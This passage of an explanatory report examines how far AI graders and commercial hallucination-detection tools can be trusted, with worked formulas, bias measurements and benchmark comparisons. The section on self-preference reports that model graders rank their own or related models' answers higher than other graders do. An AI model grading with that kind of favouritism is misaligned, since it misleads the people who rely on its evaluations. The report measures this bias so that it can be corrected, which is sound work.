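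A grader's measured agreement with the labels depends heavily on which answers are in the sample. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared about 541,000 judgements by 21 graders with the labels in three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a good result on one kind of grading is weak evidence about another.

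Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but it is too large for that. If verdicts of A, B and tie were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and the best graders' 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, not 0.5. The two measures probably describe different sets of pairs, because the raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties and the kappas apparently include them.

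If the grader gives marks on a scale, testers can also check whether it ranks answers in the same order as people do. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Yeadon and colleagues show why this needs a separate check, using the example of five essays that deserve marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives those marks in reverse order gets the average and spread exactly right, but has a rank correlation of −1.

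### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a grader's tendency to favour whichever answer appears in a particular position. Testers measure it by showing the grader each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. A grader without this bias would pick the first and second positions equally often. In the MT-Bench comparisons by Norman and colleagues, one position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 points for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

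Even a grader with no overall preference may give a different verdict when the answers swap places. Across the 12 graders that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, only 65% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. For the best two, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 87%. A common remedy is to grade every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of gradings and produces more ties.

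A bias toward longer answers is harder to test, because a longer answer may be better. Mikhailov and colleagues compared graders with people on the same pairs. People chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and graders chose it in 65%. On overall quality, the difference between graders and people was close to zero when the two answers had similar lengths, but rose to 9 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. They used a single prompt and didn't compare the effect of length on graders with its effect on people, so their result doesn't rule out a bias on other tasks.

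A model may also favour its own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

First place has rank 1, so a positive number means that the author ranked the answer higher than the others did. Because every model ranks the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased simply for writing good answers. All eight favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. (About an eighth of the average is a side effect of the method: when the other seven move their own answers up, everyone else's move down.)

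The models favored their own answers even without a rubric, by an average of 1.26 places on 100 of the questions. Showing them who wrote each answer reduced the bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions. The most likely explanation is that models rank answers in their own style higher, in which case hiding names won't help much. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models rank their own work higher than other models do, but not which ranking is closer to a doctor's.

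Mikhailov and colleagues compared the graders' judgements with human preferences. In nine of 12 pairings of a grader with a model from its own family, the grader favoured the related model's answers by 5 to 11 points. But GPT-4o-mini marked down GPT-4's answers, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly marked down its own.

Taking a majority vote among graders from different companies did not beat the best single grader in *PRIMEAPE*. The majority vote of the five best graders matched the human label 68.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best single grader and 66.0% for always giving the most common label for each criterion. Voting works well when graders make different mistakes, but these five agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). Only one annotator labelled each pair, with a second person reviewing the work, so some of the graders' apparent errors may be differences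 of taste.

Reading the grader's explanations is not much of a safeguard either, because an explanation can be coherent even when the verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, when the grader's verdict disagreed with the human label, people who read only the explanation correctly identified the verdict 87% of the time.

### Problems the grader cannot solve

A grader that isn't given a reference answer has to know the right answer, or at least recognise a mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that graders lean towards approving answers, and that they are much better at catching wrong ones when they can solve the problem themselves. A weak grader on a hard test will therefore tend to approve many wrong answers (low specificity) and make every model look better than it is.

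One remedy is to have the grader solve the problem first and use its own solution as the reference. This helps when the solution is right, but a wrong solution may lead the grader to reject correct answers.

The same difficulty arises when a model checks its own work, as coding agents do when they review their changes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured generator–evaluator self-consistency, which is how often a model's verdict on its own output fits the instruction it was following to produce it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. If it picks another option, it made a mistake in either the rewriting or the answering.

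The study ran such tests on ten models and 491 concepts, and found large differences between models. It then compared the results with medical cases in which doctors had confirmed a model's mistake. The more consistent models repeated more of those mistakes. With only ten models, this is just an association, possibly because a model with a firm misconception applies it both when it writes an answer and when it checks one.

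### Correcting for the grader's errors

If a tester knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true accuracy from the grader's raw score. The grader accepts two kinds of answer: correct ones that it rightly passes and wrong ones that it lets through. If the true accuracy is θ, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

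observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. One of its examples is a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

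| True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 66% | (0.66 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 60% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 78% | (0.78 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 80% |

The grader overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, so a 20-point gap looks like 12 points. As long as its error rates are the same for both models, the grader multiplies the true gap between them by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.6, so the models stay in the right order.

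The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] ÷ (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers graded, θ is the corrected rate, s₁ is the sensitivity and s₀ is the specificity. People labelled m₁ answers as correct and m₀ as incorrect. The three terms in the brackets are, in order, the uncertainty from the test itself, the specificity and the sensitivity.

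Suppose the grader in the table marks 1,000 answers and accepts 66%, and people have labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The variance is about 0.0025, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the usual margin of error) of about 60% ± 10 points. An interval calculated from the raw score alone would be 66% ± 3 points, which is narrower but excludes the true value. In simulations with these settings, Lee and colleagues found that intervals based on raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it took one of a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

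Other testers use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a grader to decide whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, a program resamples the 82 papers, redraws the sensitivity and specificity, and applies the formula. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

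### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If that value is close to zero, the grader barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and small errors in the estimated sensitivity or specificity become large errors in the corrected rate. Too few labels can also make the corrected rate unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

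A more serious problem is that testers often estimate the grader's error rates once and then use them for every model. For example, models A and B might both be right 70% of the time, but B's wrong answers might be more persuasive. The grader accepts 90% of right answers from both models, but it rejects 70% of A's wrong answers and only 50% of B's. The raw scores are therefore 72% for A and 78% for B. If the tester corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets 70%, which is right, but B gets 80%, so the correction increases B's false lead from 6 points to 10. Self-preference can have the same effect, because a grader that is lenient towards its own answers has different error rates for them.

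Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse real case. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers, so he had their true accuracies. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, was far worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

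| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The gap already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction enlarged it, with an interval that didn't reveal the error. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, an alternative method, starts from the human labels for each model and adjusts them by the difference between the grader's scores on the labelled sample and on the full test. Its estimate favoured the right model but exaggerated the lead.

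Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model with their intervals, stating whether the correction used shared error rates, and making a weaker claim when the rates differ. This takes more work because people have to label answers from every model, at least until the tester has shown that the grader's error rates are similar across models.

A change in difficulty between the labelled sample and the main test does less harm. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the models answer more questions correctly in one set than in the other, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI-type methods can give wrong results then, so neither approach is always safer.

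### Grading the same answer again

A grader can also give different verdicts when it judges the same pair of answers more than once. In Yagubyan's 50 repetitions, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's majority verdict on that pair. Many pairs had rates at or near zero, while one reached 56%. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Most grading should be steadier, because these tests used closely matched pairs and small models at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

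Averaging over many items removes much of this noise. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Repeating the grading doesn't remove bias, however. Qwen 3 8B, which had the strongest position bias in the study by Norman and colleagues, was also one of the most consistent graders, with a repeat reliability of 0.99. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports the same pattern in essay marking. Most of the 12 graders gave nearly the same marks each time, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. Even the best grader's agreement with the human marks exceeded the agreement between two trained raters on only one of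 four sets of essays.

### Graders or people

One argument for using models as graders is that human marking is inconsistent too. The three people who marked the 1,151 physics answers for Yeadon and colleagues all agreed on only 77% of them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports higher agreement among a panel of models than among human examiners on 15 essays from the Thai bar exam. The difference was 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.76. A model grader can also apply the same instructions to every model's answers, which is hard to arrange with a changing team of annotators.

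But a model that marks consistently can repeat the same mistake on every answer, whereas when many people mark a test, their harshness and leniency partly cancel out. How much this matters depends on the task. Yeadon and colleagues found that rank correlations between the models' marks and human marks were above 0.6 for structured physics questions and above 0.83 for scientific plots, but close to zero for essays. Showing the models sample essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but did not improve their ranking of the essays. The low correlation for essays is partly due to the human marks, which are themselves too unreliable for any grader to match closely.

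The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automating grading can lead testers to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

Once people have labelled that sample, the tester could use their labels alone to estimate the model's accuracy. In the earlier example, 200 human labels and 1,000 grader verdicts gave 60% ± 10 points. If people had instead marked a random 200 of the model's answers, the result would have been 60% ± 7 points without a grader. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, with unlimited answers to grade and a true accuracy of 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection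 of people's votes between pairs of answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

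## What commercial evaluation tools compute

A shop that runs a customer-service assistant rarely has an answer key for the questions its customers ask. It does have the text the assistant retrieved for each question, so most commercial evaluation tools check answers against that text. Nearly all the tools return a number between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 can mean quite different things in different products.

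An invented example shows the differences. A customer asks how to return a pair of shoes, and the assistant retrieves this page:

> Customers can return shoes within 14 days of delivery. Return postage is free. Refunds take ten working days and go to the card used for the purchase.

The assistant answers:

> You can return the shoes within 14 days of delivery. Return postage is free, and the refund goes to the card you paid with. The refund takes three working days. You can also exchange the shoes in any of our shops.

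### Counting supported claims

The best-known method comes from Ragas, an open-source library. As Ragas' *Faithfulness* describes it, a model grader lists the claims in the answer, then checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text. The score is

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The shop's answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Does the page support it? | Does the page contradict it? |
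|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the shoes within 14 days of delivery | yes | no |
| Return postage is free | yes | no |
| The refund goes to the card used for payment | yes | no |
| The refund takes three working days | no | yes |
| The customer can exchange the shoes in any shop | no | no |

The page supports three of the five claims, so faithfulness is 0.6. But the formula doesn't specify how finely the grader should split the answer into claims, and other splits would be just as reasonable.

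| How the grader splits the answer | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The five claims above | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| As above, but the first claim becomes three (shoes are returnable, the limit is 14 days, the period starts on delivery) | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| The five claims, but the last becomes two (exchanges are possible, every shop accepts them) | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

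In Ragas' own example, the score also depends on how the grader splits the answer into claims. The retrieved text gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March 1879, and the answer being graded is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. Ragas splits this into a claim about the place and a claim about the date, so the score is 0.5. If the grader listed the year as a separate claim, the score would be 0.67. Adding correct statements also raises a score. If the shop's assistant added five more from the page, its score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, even though both errors remained.

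DeepEval's *Faithfulness* uses almost the same formula, but it counts "truthful" claims, meaning those that don't contradict the retrieved text. The invented offer to exchange the shoes passes that test, so the answer scores 0.8 instead of 0.6. The FAQ on the same page as this definition gives a stricter rule, under which only supported claims count, as does Confident AI, the paid platform for DeepEval users. A buyer can find out which rule the software applies by testing it on an answer with a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

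By default, an answer passes in DeepEval if it scores at least 0.5. The shop's answer passes under either rule, even though it gives the wrong refund time. A strict mode raises the threshold to 1. Users can also have DeepEval compare the answer with only the facts in the retrieved text that the grader ranks as most important. If the grader leaves out the refund time, the wrong claim about it no longer contradicts anything on the list.

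DeepEval offers two other ways to compute the metric, both of which use a separate scoring model called Jev. In hybrid mode, a language model still lists the claims, and Jev gives the probability that each one is truthful. Above 0.65 the claim counts as truthful, below 0.35 as contradictory, and in between as borderline. In the other mode, Jev rates the whole answer on three points: whether the text supports every claim, whether nothing contradicts the text, and how much of the answer has a basis in it. The first has twice the weight of each of the others. If Jev gave the shop's answer 0, 0 and 0.6, the score would be

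(2 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.15

The same product could therefore give the same answer 0.8 in one mode and 0.15 in another.

Companies usually look at averages over many answers, which don't show how the errors are spread. If 10 of 100 answers are entirely made up and the other 90 are perfect, average faithfulness is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if 50 answers each have one unsupported claim in five and the other 50 are perfect. In the second case, five times as many customers receive an answer containing something made up.

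### One verdict for the whole answer

Some tools score the whole answer without listing its claims. In Phoenix, a tool from Arize, the faithfulness check gives 1 if the retrieved text fully supports the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The shop's answer gets 0, the same as an answer with nothing true in it. The check would average 0.9 on the first set of 100 answers above and 0.5 on the second.

Phoenix also has a hallucination check for assistants that hold longer conversations or use tools. According to Arize's *Hallucination*, the grader compares the latest reply with the whole conversation, including the results of any database lookups. The assistant's earlier replies don't count as evidence, because otherwise it could support a false claim by repeating it. The check allows general knowledge, so "Most banks don't process refunds on Sundays" could pass it but fail the faithfulness check, which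 treats any added information as unfaithful. A score of 1 is good on the faithfulness check but bad on the hallucination check.

Weave, from Weights & Biases, also has a grader that returns a yes or no for each answer, and it reports the share of answers with a hallucination. According to Weights & Biases' *Use builtin scorers*, customers can rewrite the grader's prompt to use their own definition of hallucination. Two companies that quote hallucination rates from Weave may therefore have measured different things.

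Comet's *Hallucination* contains the grading prompt for Opik, the company's evaluation tool. It requires that an answer not add to the supplied text or contradict it, which is a faithfulness standard. It also includes the rule that the answer should not contradict well-established facts. If the supplied text gets a well-known fact wrong, an answer that repeats the error meets the first standard but fails the second, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority. The supplied text is optional, and without it the grader can check the answer only against its own knowledge.

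Comet describes the result as either 0 or 1, where 1 means the grader found a hallucination. But the prompt allows any number from 0 to 1 and defines only the two ends. One grader might give the shop's answer 0.4 because two of its five claims are unsupported, while another might give it 0.8 because a wrong refund time will annoy customers.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here supported and unsupported. Classifiers for this task are often much smaller than general-purpose language models, so it is practical to run them on every answer.

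Vectara, which sells a retrieval-augmented generation service, makes an evaluation model called HHEM. It takes the source text and the answer, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the answer. In one example, the source "I am in the United States" and the answer "I am in California" score 0.3, because being in the country doesn't imply being in that state. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) got better results by adding the user's question to the source text.

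Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* presents the HHEM score as a probability. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the answer contains no hallucination, and Vectara suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold. If HHEM is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers that it scores at 0.8 are fully consistent with their sources. A Ragas score is a share of claims, so a score of 0.8 means that its grader has found at least one unsupported claim in the answer.

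Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example of how much scores can differ between versions of HHEM. The source is a short description of the film *Boyhood* that doesn't mention the director or the writers. The summary adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. An early open version of HHEM scored this summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Linklater did direct the film, but he wrote it alone. HHEM's score can't distinguish the true addition from the false one, since neither is in the source.

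Vectara prefers a classifier to a model grader partly because it is faster. On a source of 4,096 tokens, HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while Ragas with GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds. Vectara also argues that a language model judging another model's output may share the other model's faults.

MiniCheck, an open-source classifier, judges one sentence at a time. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that some airlines believe they can't control the weather or labour problems, but that experts disagree. In the source, an expert disagrees about labour but accepts that airlines can't control the weather. One of the sentence's four facts is therefore unsupported, so the classifier should judge the whole sentence unsupported. To train the classifier to detect such errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact followed only from two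 sentences together. GPT-4 then wrote new versions without one of the two sentences, which usually left the fact unsupported.

When there are several documents, *MiniCheck* scores the sentence against each one and counts it as supported if the highest score is above 0.5. This works if a single document contains all the evidence. If one page gives the return period and another lists the shoes that qualify, a sentence that combines the two may fail unless the tester joins the pages first.

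Galileo's Luna works at a finer level. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024), in *Luna*, trained a model with 440 million parameters to estimate, for every token in an answer, the probability that the source supports it. When the source is too long to read at once, the software cuts it into windows and scores the answer against each window. It then computes

support for a token = its highest support in any window

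hallucination probability = 1 − support for the least supported token

Their example is an answer that calls Washington, D.C. the capital of the US and says that it was founded in 1791, with the evidence for the two facts in different windows. With invented probabilities, and phrases in place of single tokens, the calculation looks like this:

| Phrase | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Highest |
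|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the capital of the US" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| "was founded in 1791" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The less supported phrase has a support of 0.90, so the hallucination probability is 0.10. A tool that checked the whole answer against each of the three windows separately would have found part of the answer unsupported each time.

Belyi and colleagues trained Luna on labels from GPT-4-turbo, so at best it reproduces that model's judgement cheaply. They counted a whole sentence as unsupported if the source supported only part of it, which also shaped what Luna learned.

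Its successor, Luna-2, is a language model trained to put nearly all its probability on two tokens, "true" and "false". Galileo's *Evals You Can Trust Without the Bill* gives the formula:

confidence = p(true) ÷ [p(true) + p(false)]

With probabilities of 0.72 and 0.24, the confidence is 0.75. The model produces a verdict in only one step because it doesn't write out any reasoning.

Patronus AI's Lynx is a larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters that Patronus trained further on labelled answers. It writes out its reasoning and ends with PASS or FAIL. According to the prompt that Sardana reproduces, an answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds information that isn't in it.

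The table shows how these tools should score the shop's answer if they make no mistakes.

| Tool | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | share of claims that the page supports | 0.6 |
| DeepEval (main definition) | share of claims that the page doesn't contradict | 0.8 |
| Arize Phoenix | whether the page supports the whole answer | 0 |
| Weave | whether the answer contains a hallucination | yes |
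| Comet Opik | how unfaithful the whole answer is | above 0 |
| Vectara HHEM | probability that the whole answer is consistent with the page | near 0 |
| Luna | probability that the answer contains a hallucination | near 1 |
| Lynx | whether the answer is faithful | FAIL |

The large cloud companies sell similar checks to customers who already run applications on their platforms. Microsoft offers Azure Groundedness Detection, Google offers Check Grounding, and Amazon includes its check in Bedrock Guardrails. "Groundedness" is another word for faithfulness. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* lists checks for groundedness, relevance, safety and correctness, which run on language models that Databricks hosts.

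### Asking the model again

Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) works with any language model and has no classifier of its own. Sardana describes it as combining three signals: the model's own assessment of the answer, the answer's agreement with other answers the model gives to the same prompt, and the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

The second signal relies on a model's tendency to vary its answer when it is guessing. If the shop's assistant answered the refund question five times and gave three, ten, five, seven and ten working days, the disagreement would be a good reason to distrust all five answers. But if it misread the page in the same way each time, the answers would agree and this signal would miss the error. Sardana doesn't give the weights TLM uses to combine the signals, so a reader can't work out from the study why a particular answer got a low score.

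TLM also differs from the tools above in what it is meant to detect. Sardana uses "hallucination" to mean any incorrect answer, whether or not it departs from the source.

### Relevancy and retrieval

An answer can be faithful and still miss the question. Ragas measures this with a metric called answer relevancy. A language model reads the answer and writes three questions that it could be answering. Software then converts these and the user's question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The score is the average similarity between the user's question and the generated ones. In Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the formula is

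answer relevancy = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (gᵢ · q) ÷ (|gᵢ| |q|)

where q is the embedding of the user's question, gᵢ is the embedding of the i-th generated question, and N is the number of generated questions. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the similarities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the answer scores 0.90.

For example, if someone asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer is only that France is in western Europe, all three generated questions will probably be only about location. That difference from the original question lowers the score. According to Ragas, however, the metric doesn't evaluate factual accuracy. In its example, the correct reply that the first Super Bowl took place on 15 January 1967 scores 0.92. A reply with the wrong year would lead to much the same questions and score about as well. A direct and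 correct answer can also score below 1 just because the generated questions are worded differently from the original.

Context precision is a score for the search step. It is high when the relevant passages come before the irrelevant ones. Ragas' *Context Precision* defines it as

context precision = Σ (precision at k × vₖ) ÷ number of relevant passages retrieved

Here vₖ is 1 if the passage in position k is relevant and 0 otherwise, and precision at k is the share of the first k passages that are relevant. Suppose the software retrieves three passages, and the first and third are relevant. The precision is 1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83. If the irrelevant passage came first, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.58.

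The denominator of context precision includes only relevant passages that the search found. If the answer needs two pages and the search finds only one of them but puts it first, context precision is still a perfect 1. Comet's overview of Opik's metrics instead describes context precision as a check that the answer uses only relevant context, so it scores the answer rather than the search.

To decide which passages are relevant, Ragas can have a grader compare each one with a reference answer or, if there is none, with the assistant's own reply. The second method is unreliable when the reply is wrong. In the earlier example, the search found the shop's old page, and the assistant answered "30 days" instead of "14 days". The page matches the reply, so it counts as relevant and the search gets a perfect score. The answer also scores high on the other two measures, because it is faithful to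 the page and responds directly to the question. A customer who relies on it may still send the shoes back too late.

### What the scores leave out

Faithfulness scores also ignore omissions. If the page adds that worn shoes don't qualify and the assistant leaves this out, the page may still support every claim the assistant does make. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, has a metric called *Context Adherence* for whether the answer sticks to the supplied text. It describes a companion metric, completeness, as whether the answer includes all the relevant information in that text.

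An answer that makes no claims, such as "I couldn't find that in our returns policy", is also awkward to score. The Ragas formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, so the software needs a special rule. Belyi and colleagues instructed their labelling model to count such statements as supported, so Luna learned not to penalise them.

"Consistency" means agreement with the source in Vectara's "factual consistency score" and in Splunk's definition of context adherence. Neither metric measures whether an assistant gives the same answer when someone repeats a question. An assistant that answers "14 days" on Monday and "30 days" on Tuesday gets a full score both times if each answer matches the page it retrieved that day.

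Some products combine several checks into one label. Weights & Biases' *Evaluate using local scorers* describes a trust level that is low if an answer fails a check for toxicity, hallucination or relevance of the retrieved text, and medium if it fails only on fluency or coherence. The level is high if the answer passes all five checks. None of the checks compares the answer with the facts, so a false answer can still be rated high.

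Most of these platforms also monitor the application as it runs. They log each request, add up the cost and record how long the model takes to respond. These are direct measurements, and the recorded response times are seldom wrong. A hallucination rate depends on a model's grading of the answers, so it is subject to the grader biases described earlier, but platforms often show it next to the response times. Weave, for instance, prints the average response time directly below the share of answers with a hallucination.

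### Defaults, shared parts and ownership

Many customers will keep the default grading model, and that default can change. DeepEval currently uses GPT-5.4. Comet names GPT-4o as the default on the page for its hallucination metric and the much smaller GPT-5-nano in its overview. Weights & Biases calibrated its built-in scorers on OpenAI models and warns customers who might switch to others. A score is therefore hard to compare with last year's unless someone recorded which model produced each one. This also applies to scores from classifiers. Vectara's *Evaluate Factual Consistency API Definition* gives HHEM 2.2 as the default, while its page on evaluating summaries refers to version 2.3.

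Some evaluation tools are easier for outsiders to inspect than others. Comet prints its prompt, Arize publishes its prompts on GitHub, and anyone can download *MiniCheck* or the open version of Vectara's HHEM. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* explains that the open model derives from Google's T5 and works only in English. The commercial version covers 11 languages, but Vectara describes its underlying model only as "more advanced".

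Several products are also built from the same parts:

- Ragas can use the open version of HHEM to check claims, in place of a model grader.
- Weave's local hallucination check is HHEM 2.1, and two of its other metrics are based on Ragas.
- Databricks lets customers run Ragas metrics inside its own platform.
- Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* describes a catalogue of graders that the company maintains with partners such as Ragas. In *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, Langfuse calls the claim-counting formula standard and credits Ragas with popularising it.

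If two of these products both give an assistant a faithfulness score of 95%, the second score may add little evidence, because both products may run the same check.

Ownership matters most when a company scores the answers it produces. Vectara's service writes summaries for customers and can attach an HHEM score to each one. Vectara also uses HHEM to rank other companies' models on a public leaderboard. Galileo developed and sold Luna. Splunk now sells Luna models and describes Luna-2 as in-house technology. Splunk promises that its Eval-G1 evaluators will always return the same verdict for the same input, and argues that this makes them trustworthy, though a repeatable verdict can still be wrong.

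## How commercial tools perform against human judgement

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups compared evaluation tools with human labels, with widely different results. In one test, two commercial tools matched the human labels about 90% of the time. In another, six tools matched them between 54% and 62% of the time, and a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 55%. Some of the tools in both tests use the same method, in which a language model compares the answer with its source, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

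### A hundred cases with planted errors

The 90% figure comes from Ermut's *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, a comparison that the industry-analysis site AIMultiple updated in June 2026. AIMultiple makes none of the tools. The test has 50 factual questions, each with a source text, a right answer and an invented wrong one, which gives 100 cases. For example, one question asks where the Oberoi Group has its headquarters, with Delhi as the right answer and Mumbai as the wrong one.

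| Tool | Wrong answers caught (of 50) | Right answers flagged (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave | 43 | 2 | 91% |
| Phoenix | 42 | 2 | 90% |
| Comet Opik | 22 | 0 | 72% |

Weave and Phoenix differ by one answer. Opik missed more than half of the errors, and Ermut suggests that Comet designed it to avoid false alarms. The cut-off for flagging an answer could also be responsible, since Opik's prompt lets the grader return any number from 0 to 1 and Ermut doesn't state which numbers counted as a flag. Ermut also doesn't state which language models did the grading.

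Errors like Mumbai are about as easy as errors get. The answer makes one claim, and the source contradicts it.

### Answers to drug-information questions

Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* uses much harder material. The company sells a detector and also built the benchmark, PlaceboBench. To build it, Blue Guardrails took 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres and had seven models answer each one from official European Medicines Agency documents. People then went through the 483 answers and marked every passage that the documents didn't support.

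Depending on the model, between 24% and 65% of answers contained at least one mistake, although the models hadn't been asked to make any. According to the news site AI-Radar, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate and tended to add clinical protocols or tests that weren't in the documents. Such additions are hard to catch because the detector has to establish that nothing in a long document supports them.

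Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails was the most accurate of the six outside tools, at 62.3%. Ragas, using GPT-5.2 as its grader, reached 62.0%, and Vectara's HHEM came last at 53.6%. A useful tool has to beat about 55%, the score of a program that flags no answers, since about 45% of the answers are bad. Bedrock Guardrails beat that baseline by about 7 points, and HHEM fell short of it. Blue Guardrails instead compares the tools with a program that flags every answer, which would score about 45%.

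The way the test set its thresholds may have made some of the tools look worse than they are. HHEM, Ragas and Bedrock Guardrails return a score, so somebody has to choose the cut-off for a flag. Blue Guardrails tried different thresholds for each of the three and kept the one with the highest F1, which here combines the precision and recall of the flags. If a tester picks the cut-off on the same answers that the test uses, as Blue Guardrails appears to have done, the tool usually looks better than it is, because the cut-off fits the accidents of those answers. But the headline figure here is accuracy, and the threshold with the best F1 can have a poor accuracy. Suppose 45% of answers are bad and a detector has two possible cut-offs:

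| | Bad answers caught | Clean answers passed | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious cut-off | 60% | 80% | 0.65 | 71% |
| Eager cut-off | 90% | 35% | 0.67 | 60% |

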